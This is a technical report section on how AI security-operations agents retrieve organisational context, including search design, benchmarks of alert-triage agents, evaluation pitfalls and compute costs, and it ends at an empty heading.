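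Chauhan and Agarwal measured how often merging keyword and vector search results does harm, using seven public collections on subjects such as scientific claims and financial questions. Compared with vector search alone, reciprocal rank fusion ranked relevant documents lower on 15–33% of queries, and its average result was worse on five collections. A weighted sum of rescaled scores, with 70% of the weight on vector search, improved the average on all seven but still ranked relevant documents lower on 8–21% of queries. It did the most harm on queries where only keyword search had a relevant document in its top ten, ranking relevant documents lower than keyword search alone on 87–95% of them. These made up at most 7% of queries in any collection, but they are probably far more common in a SOC, where questions constantly name hosts and accounts.

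Host names, addresses and account names therefore need exact lookup. The software can read them from the alert's fields, request every record whose host field equals "BKP-07", and pass the results on without putting them through the merged ranking. The merged search is still useful for questions that depend on meaning, such as how the SOC handles the first backup from a new server.

Agents can also do exact searches themselves. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) asked agents 116 questions about long chat histories. The agents used either vector search or grep, a standard program that finds lines containing a given string or pattern. When the results went straight into the context window, agents scored 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points higher with grep in all ten combinations of model and agent software. When the software wrote the results to a file that the agents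 had to open, they scored higher with vector search in five of the ten.

The comparison is rough, because in half of the combinations the agent also received 15 vector results at the start, whichever tool it had. Scores also varied between experiments: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, using grep on the full histories, scored 76.7% in one and 94.0% in another. Still, the questions were like questions about logons in that they often depended on exact dates and numbers. *GrepSeek* (2026) also gives the result some support. Its agent, trained to search raw text, scored best on five of eight question-answering benchmarks.

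### Re-ranking, filtering and handing over

A re-ranker is a model that processes the question together with one candidate passage and scores how well they match. It can detect that a passage names the right host, which a comparison of separate vectors for the question and passage easily misses. It is too slow to run on the whole index, so the software gives it a short list, which has ten passages in the aviation system. If both notes reach that list, a good re-ranker should put the one about BKP-07 first, but it can't recover a passage that an earlier step dropped.

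Re-ranking also causes new mistakes. Chauhan and Agarwal found that on the three collections where re-ranking improved every kind of search, it repaired 71–90% of the queries that merging had harmed. But it also harmed other queries, so the share of harmed queries fell by a third on one collection and did not fall on the other two.

The software must also remove passages the reader isn't allowed to see. It should do this inside both searches, so that restricted passages never enter a list. Filtering afterwards can leave too few results. For example, if eight of the top ten passages come from restricted cases about staff, only two remain, even though there are permitted matches at rank 11 and below. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that puts an agent on top of a company's existing search software and keeps that software's access controls. The firm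 must still decide whose access rights apply. When someone from the infrastructure team asks the SOC's agent a question, the search should return only what both the person and the agent are allowed to read. Ordinary software, rather than the model, has to enforce this, because a model that has already read a restricted passage may repeat it.

The software should also filter records by date, comparing the time of the event with the times at which each record became true and stopped being true. The agent needs the facts that held at 03:10 on 2 December. Sorting by newest first is not enough, because if an analyst reopens the case in March, the search would return whoever owns the server in March. For the change ticket, the software needs the full status history, so that it takes into account a withdrawal at 17:00 the day before.

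Finally, the software places the remaining passages in the context window, each under a line with its source, record number, date and status. For the ticket, this line could be "CHG-2291, change-ticket system, approved, read at 03:14". In trials before release, Suresh and colleagues found that titles and file names helped the model tell similar search results apart. The line also lets an analyst check the passage later.

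### One search, several rounds or a graph

The 03:10 alert includes the host's name, so the agent can find everything it needs by running a few lookups at once. If an alert gave only an IP address, the agent would have to identify the device before it could search for the change ticket, because the ticket lists the name BKP-07 and not the address.

Researchers call this a multi-hop question. Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, give the example of asking where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. The performer is Kevin Drew and the city is Toronto, but the question mentions neither, so a single search returns passages about greyhound dogs and a person named Darling. Kang and Li measured how often each method gave the model every passage it needed:

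| Method | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions | Four-hop questions | Average words given to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector search | 46% | 7% | 1% | 870 |
| Six graph methods | 33–61% | 6–28% | 0–19% | 470–12,390 |
| Four earlier methods with several rounds | 59–83% | 19–41% | 2–14% | 750–2,590 |
| DeFT-RAG | 76% | 46% | 18% | 390 |

DeFT-RAG, Kang and Li's method, has the model write one complete sub-question at a time, search for the answer, record it in a table and use the table to write the next sub-question. A small second model removes irrelevant passages. The earlier figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but DeFT-RAG also helped a newer one. With Qwen3.6, it answered 64% of the questions correctly, against 40% for a single vector search.

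The graph methods did poorly because they built their graphs automatically from text and most searched only once, starting from the names in the question, so they rarely got past the first missing name. That problem may not apply to a firm's own records. A graph built from an asset inventory has links of known types, such as "owned by" or "backs up", and software can follow a chosen chain of links to its end. Results for graphs built from text also depend heavily on the test. *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026) compared three graph or tree methods with plain vector search and found that the methods' ranking on some datasets was the reverse of their ranking on others.

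Suresh and colleagues tested search in rounds on long web pages. In each round, their agent can send up to five differently worded queries at once, search inside a document or open it at a chosen line, and then decide what to do next. With one search, the top result covered 8.4% of the relevant documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised this to 49.6% with an average of 4.5 tool calls. This sixfold gain is partly due to a weak starting point, because Microsoft's search software favours speed over accuracy. The best embedding model reached 27.8% in one search, and the gain over that was less than twofold. Searching in rounds also used 2.6 times as many tokens, which a later section discusses.

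The agent did badly when a question had many relevant documents. Its best score was 7.1% on one set of questions with about seven relevant documents each. A search that returns only the best few matches is the wrong tool for such questions, which a SOC asks whenever it wants to find every machine that a stolen account has accessed.

An agent can search in several rounds without making many more searches. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) tested agents on finding the code files behind a reported fault. Agents allowed several rounds did better than agents allowed one, averaging 2.06 searches compared with 2.00. For triage, a sensible order is to look up every name in the alert first and start another round only when a result contains a new name. The software should also limit the number of rounds, and an agent that reaches the limit should report what it could not find.

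### Summarising the logs before the search

So far the agent has searched notes and records, but most of the evidence of an attack is in telemetry, the logs that systems write about their own activity. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that condenses these logs before retrieval. It first runs a library of fixed queries, each of which selects one kind of event, such as a file download or a logon, and counts the matches by address, account or domain. It then turns each result into a passage, embeds it, and retrieves the seven passages closest to a question such as "Which account was on the infected computer?" The model receives these passages with a short description of the network, and must end its reply with a final answer and the names of the files it used.

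One scenario, with 3,694 log events, shows why the counts help. Alerts from Suricata, an intrusion-detection program, identified an infected address but not a user. The logon records linked the same address to a user and a computer, and the download records showed that it had fetched a script from the attacker's server. The address appeared in all three summaries, so the model could connect them.

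Cadet and colleagues tested eight models on 17 malware exercises from public training sites, with 94,948 log events and 129 questions. They measured recall, here the share of the correct addresses, names and other indicators that a model reported. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 94%, DeepSeek V3 89%, a local Llama model 81% and four GPT models 64–69%. Most of these models are now old, but the effect of the number of passages is still informative:

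| Passages retrieved | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 46% |
| 3 | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| 7 | 94% | 89% | 68% |
| 14 | 94% | 89% | 64% |

More passages helped only models that could combine them. On the 42 questions whose answers were spread over several passages, Claude found 89% of the indicators, while the GPT models found 47–53%. The exercises and their solutions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, but Claude's low score with one passage suggests that it was mostly using the evidence rather than recalling solutions.

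The evidence for retrieval itself is weaker than the headline scores suggest. Cadet and colleagues compared the pipeline with raw logs in only one scenario, where Claude's recall was 100% with the pipeline and 50% with raw logs. With raw logs, the model received only the earliest 158 events, about 4% of the log, and the attack came later. This shows that cutting off a log loses evidence, but a better selection of raw events might have avoided that loss. In another test, of an attack on a Windows network, Claude and DeepSeek found 25 of 26 attack steps and reported no false ones. In that test, nine queries produced nine passages and the model received all of them, so the result is evidence for the summaries but not for the search.

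The query library is the main limit. Cadet and colleagues developed it for the attacks they tested, and if no query covers an attack, there is no passage to retrieve. Summaries can also drop evidence. One query kept only the ten most frequent values, so it left out the eleventh server controlled by the attacker. At the fictional firm, a list of the ten hosts from which svc-backup logs on most often would leave out BKP-07, because svc-backup has logged on from it only once. A firm that uses such summaries should add a list of values seen for the first time.

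### Writing a new query for each question

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) presents Sieve, a system that writes a new program for each question instead of relying on a fixed library. A SIEM usually needs a separate parser for each type of log to turn its lines into named fields. These parsers take a lot of work to maintain, but searching the raw text instead requires the analyst to know every way the log can word an event.

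Sieve works in four steps:

1. Ordinary software finds the different line formats in the log and keeps one example of each. The log types tested had between 7 and 496 formats.
2. A language model receives the question, the examples and 100 random lines, and writes a short program.
3. The program runs over the whole log in a closed environment, without network access or permission to write files elsewhere.
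4. If the program crashes, breaks a safety rule or returns the wrong columns, the model sees the error and tries again, up to four times.

The rows the program returns are the answer. The model never reads most of the log, so a question about millions of lines needs no more model input than one about thousands. An analyst can read the program and run it again.

Luo and colleagues wrote 133 questions about five types of log, which had 659,045 lines in total. Eighty questions were simple, such as finding failed logons. The other 53 required counting or linking events, such as finding users who logged on from two addresses within 60 seconds. Answers were scored by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of returned rows that are correct) and has a maximum of 1.

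| Method | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Short scripts written by people | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Sieve with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.97 | 0.91 |

On complex questions, the error (1 minus F1) fell from 0.34 to 0.10. Luo and colleagues wrote the human scripts themselves, to imitate an analyst with a few minutes to work, so an expert who knows the log would probably do better. Most of the gain came from covering all the formats. For one question about the servers that assign network addresses, Sieve found all 152,000 matching lines, while the human script found 42,000 because it looked for only two types of message.

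In a separate set of runs, GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 overall, against 0.95 for Gemini. Luo and colleagues developed the instructions with Gemini, which may explain part of the gap. When GPT-5.4 failed completely, its program ran without an error but returned the wrong rows. Retries cannot catch this kind of mistake, and it can be hard to see. For example, on a question about invalid sequences of messages, nearly all the rows returned by one of Gemini's programs were correct, but it found only 19% of the rows it should have.

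For the backup alert, a system like Sieve could list every host from which svc-backup has logged on to the finance database in the past 90 days, with the first date and the count. Retrieving only the best few passages cannot show that a logon is the first of its kind, because that requires checking the whole log. For questions that recur with every alert, the firm should have someone review the program once and save it for reuse, as in Cadet and colleagues' library. New programs are better reserved for questions nobody foresaw. Sieve handles one log at a time, so the agent would still have to combine the results with the ticket and the inventory.

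### Measuring retrieval by itself

An agent can reach the right verdict with poor evidence or the wrong verdict with good evidence, so a firm should test retrieval separately from the final decision. It needs a set of past alerts for which analysts have marked the records that mattered. There are two basic measures for the top k results:

- Recall at k is the number of relevant records among the top k, divided by all relevant records.
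- Precision at k is the number of relevant records among the top k, divided by k.

The agent needs four records to resolve the 03:10 alert. If the top five results contain three of them, recall at 5 is 75% and precision at 5 is 60%. If the top ten contain all four, recall at 10 is 100% but precision at 10 is 40%.

Average recall can hide the most important failure. A system that always finds the inventory entries and the old case but never the ticket has 75% recall but is useless for this alert. The firm should therefore also measure the share of alerts for which retrieval found everything needed, as Kang and Li did, and report recall for each kind of record.

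The test must also use the store as it was at the time of the alert. Otherwise, the search may find the case's own closing note and appear to work perfectly. Measured precision may be too low because analysts mark only the records they used, so a useful record that nobody marked counts as a mistake until someone reads it.

### Missed or ignored

When the agent gets an alert wrong, the first thing to check is whether the deciding fact was in the context window, because it often was. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, tested two Llama models on three sets of multi-hop questions. The retrieved text contained the answer for 77–91% of questions, but the larger model answered only 35–78% correctly. Across the three sets, the answer was present in 73–84% of the errors. The method overstates how often the model failed to use good evidence, since a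 city's name can appear in the text without the facts that make it the answer. Newer models probably do better. Even so, instructions to break the question into linked facts raised accuracy by 2–14 percentage points without changing the retrieved text.

Kang and Li also found a gap between retrieving the evidence and answering correctly. On 92 questions that one search could answer, giving GPT-4o-mini ten passages instead of five raised the share of questions with all the evidence present from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. When they kept only the necessary passages from the ten, accuracy rose to 79%, so the irrelevant passages had cancelled most of the benefit.

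To locate such failures, the software should save what each step received and passed on. Suppose the agent closed the backup alert although the infrastructure team had withdrawn the ticket:

| Last place where the withdrawal appears | What failed | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket system only | The agent used an old copy | Read the live ticket |
| The searchable store, but neither list of results | The search missed it | Look up the ticket by host name; fetch more candidates |
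| A list of results, but not the context window | Merging, re-ranking or a filter removed it | Keep exact matches out of the merged ranking; check the filter |
| The context window, but not the agent's reasoning | The model ignored it | Send fewer passages; put the status in the passage's label |
| The agent's reasoning | The model misjudged it | Change the instructions or the model |

The tester can confirm the diagnosis by changing the model's input and rerunning the investigation. If the fact was missing from the input, the tester adds the record by hand, and a correct verdict points to a retrieval problem. If the fact was present, the tester removes the irrelevant passages, and a correct verdict points to crowding. Suresh and colleagues used a version of the first check on questions about company accounts. GPT-5-mini answered 94% correctly when given the correct pages and 92% when it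 did its own searches, so better retrieval could have added only about two percentage points. Because a model may give different answers to the same input, the tester should run each version several times before deciding which step failed.

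## Checking that the added context improves decisions

An agent can retrieve every relevant record and still make no better decisions. Three of the six penetration-testing agents that Peng and colleagues tested performed better without their knowledge bases. A firm can check whether context helps by having the same model triage the same past alerts with and without organisational context.

### Running the same alerts twice

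1. Collect every confirmed attack from a chosen period and a random sample of harmless alerts. A second analyst judges them again without seeing the recorded disposition, because some dispositions are wrong.
2. Restore all records to the state they were in when each alert fired. For the 03:10 alert, the agent may see the change ticket as it stood at that minute. It must not see the analyst's confirmation from 09:20, any memory written from the case, or a later inventory entry such as "rebuilt after intrusion".
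3. Give both versions the same model, instructions, limits and access to the SIEM. Only the version with context may read the inventory, tickets, runbooks and past cases.
4. Alternate the two versions over the same days, and run each several times.
5. Compare the verdicts alert by alert, and read every case in which they differ.

Alternating runs with and without the added context guards against changes on the vendor's side. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on the same investigation questions, and its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. OpenAI had verified their account between the runs, but they could not tell whether this caused the drop. A firm that tested without context one month and with it the next could mistake such a shift for an effect of the context.

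| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Attacks missed | Attacks for which the agent closed every alert, as a share of all attacks |
| Harmless alerts closed | Harmless alerts the agent closed, as a share of all harmless alerts |
| Evidence cited | Closures that cite a record which exists, was current and supports the verdict |
| Time | Time to a verdict, plus analysts' time on escalated alerts |
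| Cost | Tokens and paid tool calls per alert |

One attack often sets off several alerts, so if the agent closes one of them, an analyst can still find the attack through another. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Over three two-day periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but another alert for each of those attacks reached an analyst.

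Someone also has to read the cited evidence. In an earlier experiment, Canale found that the models never cited an event missing from their input, yet they closed between a third and a half of the alerts where that input showed an attack.

A good result on past alerts is weak evidence that a system will detect new kinds of attack, because past alerts include only attacks that somebody recognised. In the simulation, the full system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules and 17% of attacks of other types.

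### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose that 10 of the fictional firm's 2,000 daily alerts are attacks, and that the test gives these results:

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts closed | 1,194 of 1,990 (60%) | 1,791 of 1,990 (90%) |
| Attacks missed | 2%, or one in five days | 5%, or one in two days |
| Alerts left for analysts | 806 | 209 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 60.2% | 90.0% |
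| Closed alerts that were harmless | 99.98% | 99.97% |

Accuracy rises by 30 percentage points even though the agent misses two and a half times as many attacks. Harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 199 to 1, so they almost entirely determine overall accuracy. An agent that closed every alert without reading it would be 99.5% accurate. The share of closed alerts that were harmless is also a poor measure of safety, because it barely changes when the agent misses more attacks.

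*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) reports a real case of this. Two standard statistical classifiers had the highest accuracy of the older methods, about 67%, but caught less than a quarter of the critical threats. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B, caught 85% and 96% of them, but raised false alarms on 45% and 78% of the harmless cases.

Whether the firm should accept the trade-off in the table depends on how many alerts its analysts can read. If they can read all 806 a day, adding context makes the firm miss one more attack roughly every three days. For each extra miss, the analysts have about 2,000 fewer harmless alerts to read, which is some 330 hours of work at ten minutes an alert. If they can read only 400 a day, in no particular order, then without context about half of the 806 go unread, including some five attacks a day. With context, they can read all 209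 alerts, and the firm misses one attack every two days. Canale therefore judges systems by how many attacks they find within a limit of ten false alarms a day. Simple signature rules found 73% of the simulated attacks at 4,640 false alarms a day, but none within that limit.

The benefit is also much easier to measure than the harm. A few hundred harmless alerts are enough to distinguish 60% from 90%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% miss rate from a 5% one, the firm needs between about 260 and 590 attacks. The lower figure applies if both versions mostly miss the same attacks. The fictional firm would collect that many in one to two months, but a firm with a dozen confirmed attacks a year would need more than 20 years. It can add staged attacks if it also creates the tickets and inventory entries that would accompany real ones. Without enough attacks, a small trial will tend to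 show the time saved and miss the added risk.

Very small tests are almost useless for measuring how often an agent misses attacks. Suppose a firm compares two agents on six alerts, four of them attacks. One agent catches three of the attacks and the other catches all four, so their recall is 75% and 100%. That difference comes from a single alert, and an agent that misses 30% of attacks would still catch all four 24% of the time.

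### Search tools and a better procedure

An agent may improve because it knows more about the firm, because it can search the logs, or because it investigates more carefully. Most published tests measure the last two.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced ALERT-BENCH in October 2026. It replays four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The agent receives one alert, decides what to search for, and then closes or escalates it. It can look up related alerts, search for an address or user, count alerts and look for unusual patterns. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Five common ways of organising an agent all ran on the same model, GPT-4.1. The table shows three of them, and AIDA, a procedure designed after studying their mistakes:

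| Procedure | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three searches, then a verdict | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| A verdict, then questions to check it | 70.2% | 33,438 |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 33,942 |

The simplest procedure was correct about 93% of the time but missed two in five attack alerts. Neither access to the SIEM nor using more tokens was enough.

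The transcripts suggest that empty searches led one agent to close attack alerts. This agent, which chose each search based on the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one returned a record. The agent that wrote questions to check its own work corrected 25 wrong verdicts but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

AIDA divides the work among three models. The first searches and commits to a verdict with its evidence. The second challenges that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. The third acts as a judge and either decides or requests more evidence. It can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was sufficiently complete. Of the 230 alerts AIDA sent to analysts, 218 were attack alerts.

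Much of the improvement probably came from better instructions for the first model. On a subset of 300 alerts, that model alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full procedure. The challenge and the judge cut false alarms from five to one, but used more than five times as many tokens. The instructions had also been adjusted using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which gave AIDA an advantage over the five general procedures.

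The test was in one respect easier than daily SOC work, because two rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, so missing one alert did not mean missing the attack. On a second set of recordings with different attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

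AIDA's precision would also fall where attacks make up a smaller share of alerts. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of alerts came from attacks, and 95% of AIDA's escalations were correct. With the same error rates, the fictional firm would get about 23 false alarms a day alongside its ten attacks, so only about 30% of escalations would be correct. That would still be an excellent result for a queue of 2,000 alerts.

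GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) suggests that newer models may need less help of this kind. With AIDA, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, but there are no results for newer models using the five simpler procedures.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, October 2025) separates the effect of tool access from that of procedure more directly. It compares three designs, using several thousand investigations from working SOCs. In the first, a model sees only the alert. In the second, a model can also call tools. In the third, CORTEX itself, one agent chooses the type of investigation, specialised agents gather evidence for it, and another agent weighs the results and writes the report.

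| Design | F1 on alerts needing action | False-positive rate | Tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, alert only | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 s |
| One agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 s |

Adding tools raised F1 by 0.05, and dividing the work raised it by another 0.12. This is consistent with the results of ALERT-BENCH, where agents with identical tools performed very differently.

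Neither step isolates the effect of organisational context, however. The tools returned user and asset records as well as logs, so the gain of 0.05 combines the effects of both. The specialised agents also followed calibrated criteria for each type of alert, such as treating two logins more than 500 miles apart as suspicious if nobody could have travelled that fast. Such criteria are partly a SOC's own knowledge written as procedure. Wei and colleagues report F1 and false positives but not the share of attacks missed, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Four of the seven researchers work for a security company, Fluency Security.

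### Hunting without an alert

Simbian's *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) is a harder test in which the agent has no alert to start from. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, built from recordings of real attack techniques. It writes database queries and must submit the exact time of each malicious event. To pass, it must find at least half of the evidence for every tactic (a type of attacker goal, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine).

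The original paper covers five models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of malicious events and reached the 50% mark on 5 of 13 tactics, while the other four models reached it on none. Simbian's launch results, also from April 2026, cover 11 models and 105 attack procedures, and again no model passed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives the cost of a run for three of them:

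| Model | Malicious events found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | $0.19 |

The best model cost about 95 times as much as the cheapest and found about three times as many events. Some models stopped before using all 50 allowed queries because they classified the task as complete.

These percentages understate how well the models would do in practice. Averaged over tactics, Claude Opus 4.6 found 46% of the evidence, and Security Today (2026) reports 63% for its best tactic. The gap between 46% and 4.49% is probably because a few noisy steps of an attack produce most of the malicious records. A SOC can stop an intruder without finding every one of those records, but it does need to notice each stage of the attack, and by that standard the results were still poor.

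Simbian has a commercial interest in the benchmark results. *Simbian launches AI platform for unified cyber ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the company's product, which stores information about a customer's environment and past decisions for AI agents to use. Simbian argues that models fail because they lack this stored context, better search and a more structured investigation. The benchmark doesn't test this claim, because the published comparison is between models and includes no version with the stored context added. The benchmark's recordings also have disguised names and shifted times, so an agent has no real organisation's tickets or inventory to consult.

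No results on this benchmark seem to have appeared for models released since. The launch tests did include Claude Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, and it did no better than 4.6. Newer models have done very well on a different test. Kassianik and colleagues used 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public competition in which players investigate two attacks by searching logs in Splunk, a widely used SIEM. As a check, they also asked the questions without giving the model any tools:

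| Model | Points with tools | Points from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |

The competition dates from 2017, and two of these models could earn half the points without opening a log, probably because they had seen the answers in training. The scores of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 are more convincing evidence that a model can investigate. A firm's private alerts are much less likely to have appeared in training data, which is one reason to test on them.

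These results don't show that newer models would pass Simbian's test. In the competition, the agent knew from each question what to look for, 23 of the 31 questions came with answers to earlier ones, and the agent got a hint after a wrong answer. In Simbian's test, the agent has to work out what is wrong and when to stop. Triage falls between the two, because an alert gives the agent a starting point but not a question with a definite answer.

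Other benchmarks test alert triage and incident investigation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested triage on one set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, and another of 35, five of them attacks. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the harmless alerts, but the five attacks in the second set are too few to estimate how often it misses attacks. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), agents query security logs to answer questions about an incident. In *SecRespond* (2026), they investigate a compromised practice network and write an incident report, which another model grades.

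### Evidence about context itself

Canale's simulation comes closest to a controlled test of organisational context. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, received alerts with the events behind them and facts about the people and devices involved, such as a person's role, team, usual hours and on-call status. Of the 39 attacks that reached this stage, 22 still had an open alert after the model finished. Without the facts about people and devices, only about 15 did, and the number of false alarms was the same. Repeating the run with context gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. But the result comes from one model and one simulated two-day period, and there is no matching test with the stronger Gemini 4.

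Other changes in the same simulation had effects at least as large. When Flash-Lite could search for evidence itself instead of reading a prepared summary, the share of all attacks it left open for analysts rose from 30% to 47%, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Gemini 4 left open 37% of attacks when it received alerts from a simple detection stage, and 67%, with no more false alarms, when tuned rules selected the signals and software linked them across related accounts, devices and services.

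The detection software also needs organisational records to link a person's devices and accounts. Without the device inventory, it treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated, and false alarms rose by 64% before any model had read an alert. Some of the benefit of good records may therefore come from better detection, which a comparison of two agents would not measure.

There is less evidence from real alerts. On alerts about suspicious programs, a model using REFINE's written skill caught only about two more threats than the same model without one. Such a skill mixes facts about the firm with advice on how to investigate, so even this small gain can't be attributed to context alone. ALERT-BENCH supplied no account roles, asset purposes or change records, though it suggests adding them as further tools. No published study appears to have run a current model on a company's real alerts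 with and without that company's records while keeping everything else fixed. The case for using organisational context in triage therefore rests mainly on one simulation and on examples like the 03:10 alert, which the logs alone could not settle.

A firm can fill this gap itself by running four versions instead of two. It would test plain instructions and a stricter procedure, each with and without the firm's records. At AIDA's price of about 11 cents per alert, running all four on 1,500 alerts would cost around $650, far less than paying analysts to check the labels.

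The four versions could handle the 03:10 alert differently. Without records, an agent with plain instructions may close the alert because backups run at night, while one with a stricter procedure should escalate it, which is safe but saves no work. With records but plain instructions, the agent may close the alert based on last month's similar case, even if the infrastructure team has withdrawn the ticket. Only the version with both records and the stricter procedure has the ticket's current status and an instruction to check it before closing the alert.

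## Estimating and reducing the compute cost

Sending four short facts with each alert would cost the fictional firm under $8 a day if the agent made one call per alert. But a careful investigation may take a dozen calls, and each call includes everything from the earlier ones. The number of calls therefore affects the bill at least as much as the amount of stored context.

### Reading, writing and remembering

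To handle a request, a model first processes the whole input, a phase called prefill, and then writes its reply one token at a time, a phase called decode (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Break the Cache*).

Most of the work in both phases is multiplying numbers by the model's weights. Each weight in use takes one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the usual approximation:

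operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Only active parameters count towards the compute estimate, because many large models use just part of the network for each token. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so this example uses the open model Qwen3-32B. All of its roughly 32 billion parameters are active, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token.

Attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, adds to this. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. To process a new token, it compares that token with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to weight those tokens' values. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Processing each new token therefore takes about 4 × layers × heads × head size extra operations for each earlier token. For Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers and 64 heads of size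 128, that is about 2.1 million.

In attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the total work of attention grows with the square of the input's length. Attention adds about 3% to the work of processing a token that follows 1,000 others, and doubles it for a token that follows 30,000. Qwen3-32B needs about 95 times as many operations to read 200,000 tokens as to read 8,000, although the text is only 25 times as long. Some newer models avoid part of this growth because many of their layers compare each token only with nearby ones.

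The software stores the keys and values so that the model does not have to compute them again for each token it writes. This store is the key-value cache. Its size per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Qwen3-32B has eight key-value heads, shared among its 64 attention heads, and usually stores each number in two bytes. Each token therefore takes 262,144 bytes, about a quarter of a megabyte. An input of 200,000 tokens takes 52 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model's weights. This memory limits how many alerts one machine can process at once.

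Writing a token takes about as many operations as reading one but uses the hardware less efficiently. The processor reads thousands of tokens together (prefill), but when writing (decode) it has to fetch the weights and the key-value cache from memory again for every token. Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output as for input on their current main models.

### Reading the same text twelve times

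Suppose the first call of an investigation contains P tokens, and each step adds r tokens, made up of the model's request and the tool's result. Call number k then contains P + (k − 1)r tokens. Over n calls, the agent reads:

total input = nP + rn(n − 1)/2

At the fictional firm, P is 8,000 tokens. Of these, 6,000 are standing context, such as the instruction file and a written triage skill. The other 2,000 hold the basic instructions, the tool descriptions and the alert. An investigation takes 12 calls, and each step adds 3,000 tokens.

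| Part of the input | Calculation | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Standing context | 12 × 6,000 | 72,000 |
| Instructions, tools and alert | 12 × 2,000 | 24,000 |
| Requests and results from earlier steps | 3,000 × 66 | 198,000 |
| Total | | 294,000 |

For 2,000 alerts, this comes to 588 million tokens a day. The last call for each alert contains only 41,000 tokens, so the agent processes about seven times as much text per alert as its context window ever holds at once.

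Replacing the 6,000 tokens of standing context with a full asset inventory of 200,000 tokens would raise the total to about 2.6 million tokens per alert. Extra steps also add many tokens, because the second term of the formula grows with the square of n. The model reads 93,000 tokens in an investigation of six calls, less than a third of what it reads in one of twelve. This growth helps explain why runs with up to 50 queries in Simbian's benchmark cost as much as $18.

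### Indexing and re-ranking

Search takes little compute compared with the agent's reading. Suppose the firm has 100,000 passages of 400 tokens, or 40 million tokens. The largest embedding model in Chauhan and Agarwal's tests has 596 million parameters, so it would need about 48 quadrillion operations to embed them all. Qwen3-32B would need more than that to investigate two alerts. Once the index exists, comparing a question with all 100,000 vectors takes less compute than reading one token with Qwen3-32B.

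Re-indexing normally covers only the passages that have changed, but if the firm changes its embedding model, it has to embed everything again because vectors from different models are not comparable. Building a graph or summarising every passage costs more, since a language model has to read all the text. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens, so reading 40 million tokens once costs $160.

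A re-ranker with 600 million parameters needs about 30 trillion operations to score 50 candidate passages of 500 tokens each. Qwen3-32B needs about as many to process 470 tokens once. The re-ranker therefore saves at least as much compute as it uses if it keeps one irrelevant passage out of the context window.

Hosted search has its own fees. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 file searches and $0.10 a day for each gigabyte stored beyond the first, according to its *Flagship models* price list. Three searches per alert would cost the firm $15 a day.

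### Paying less to read it again

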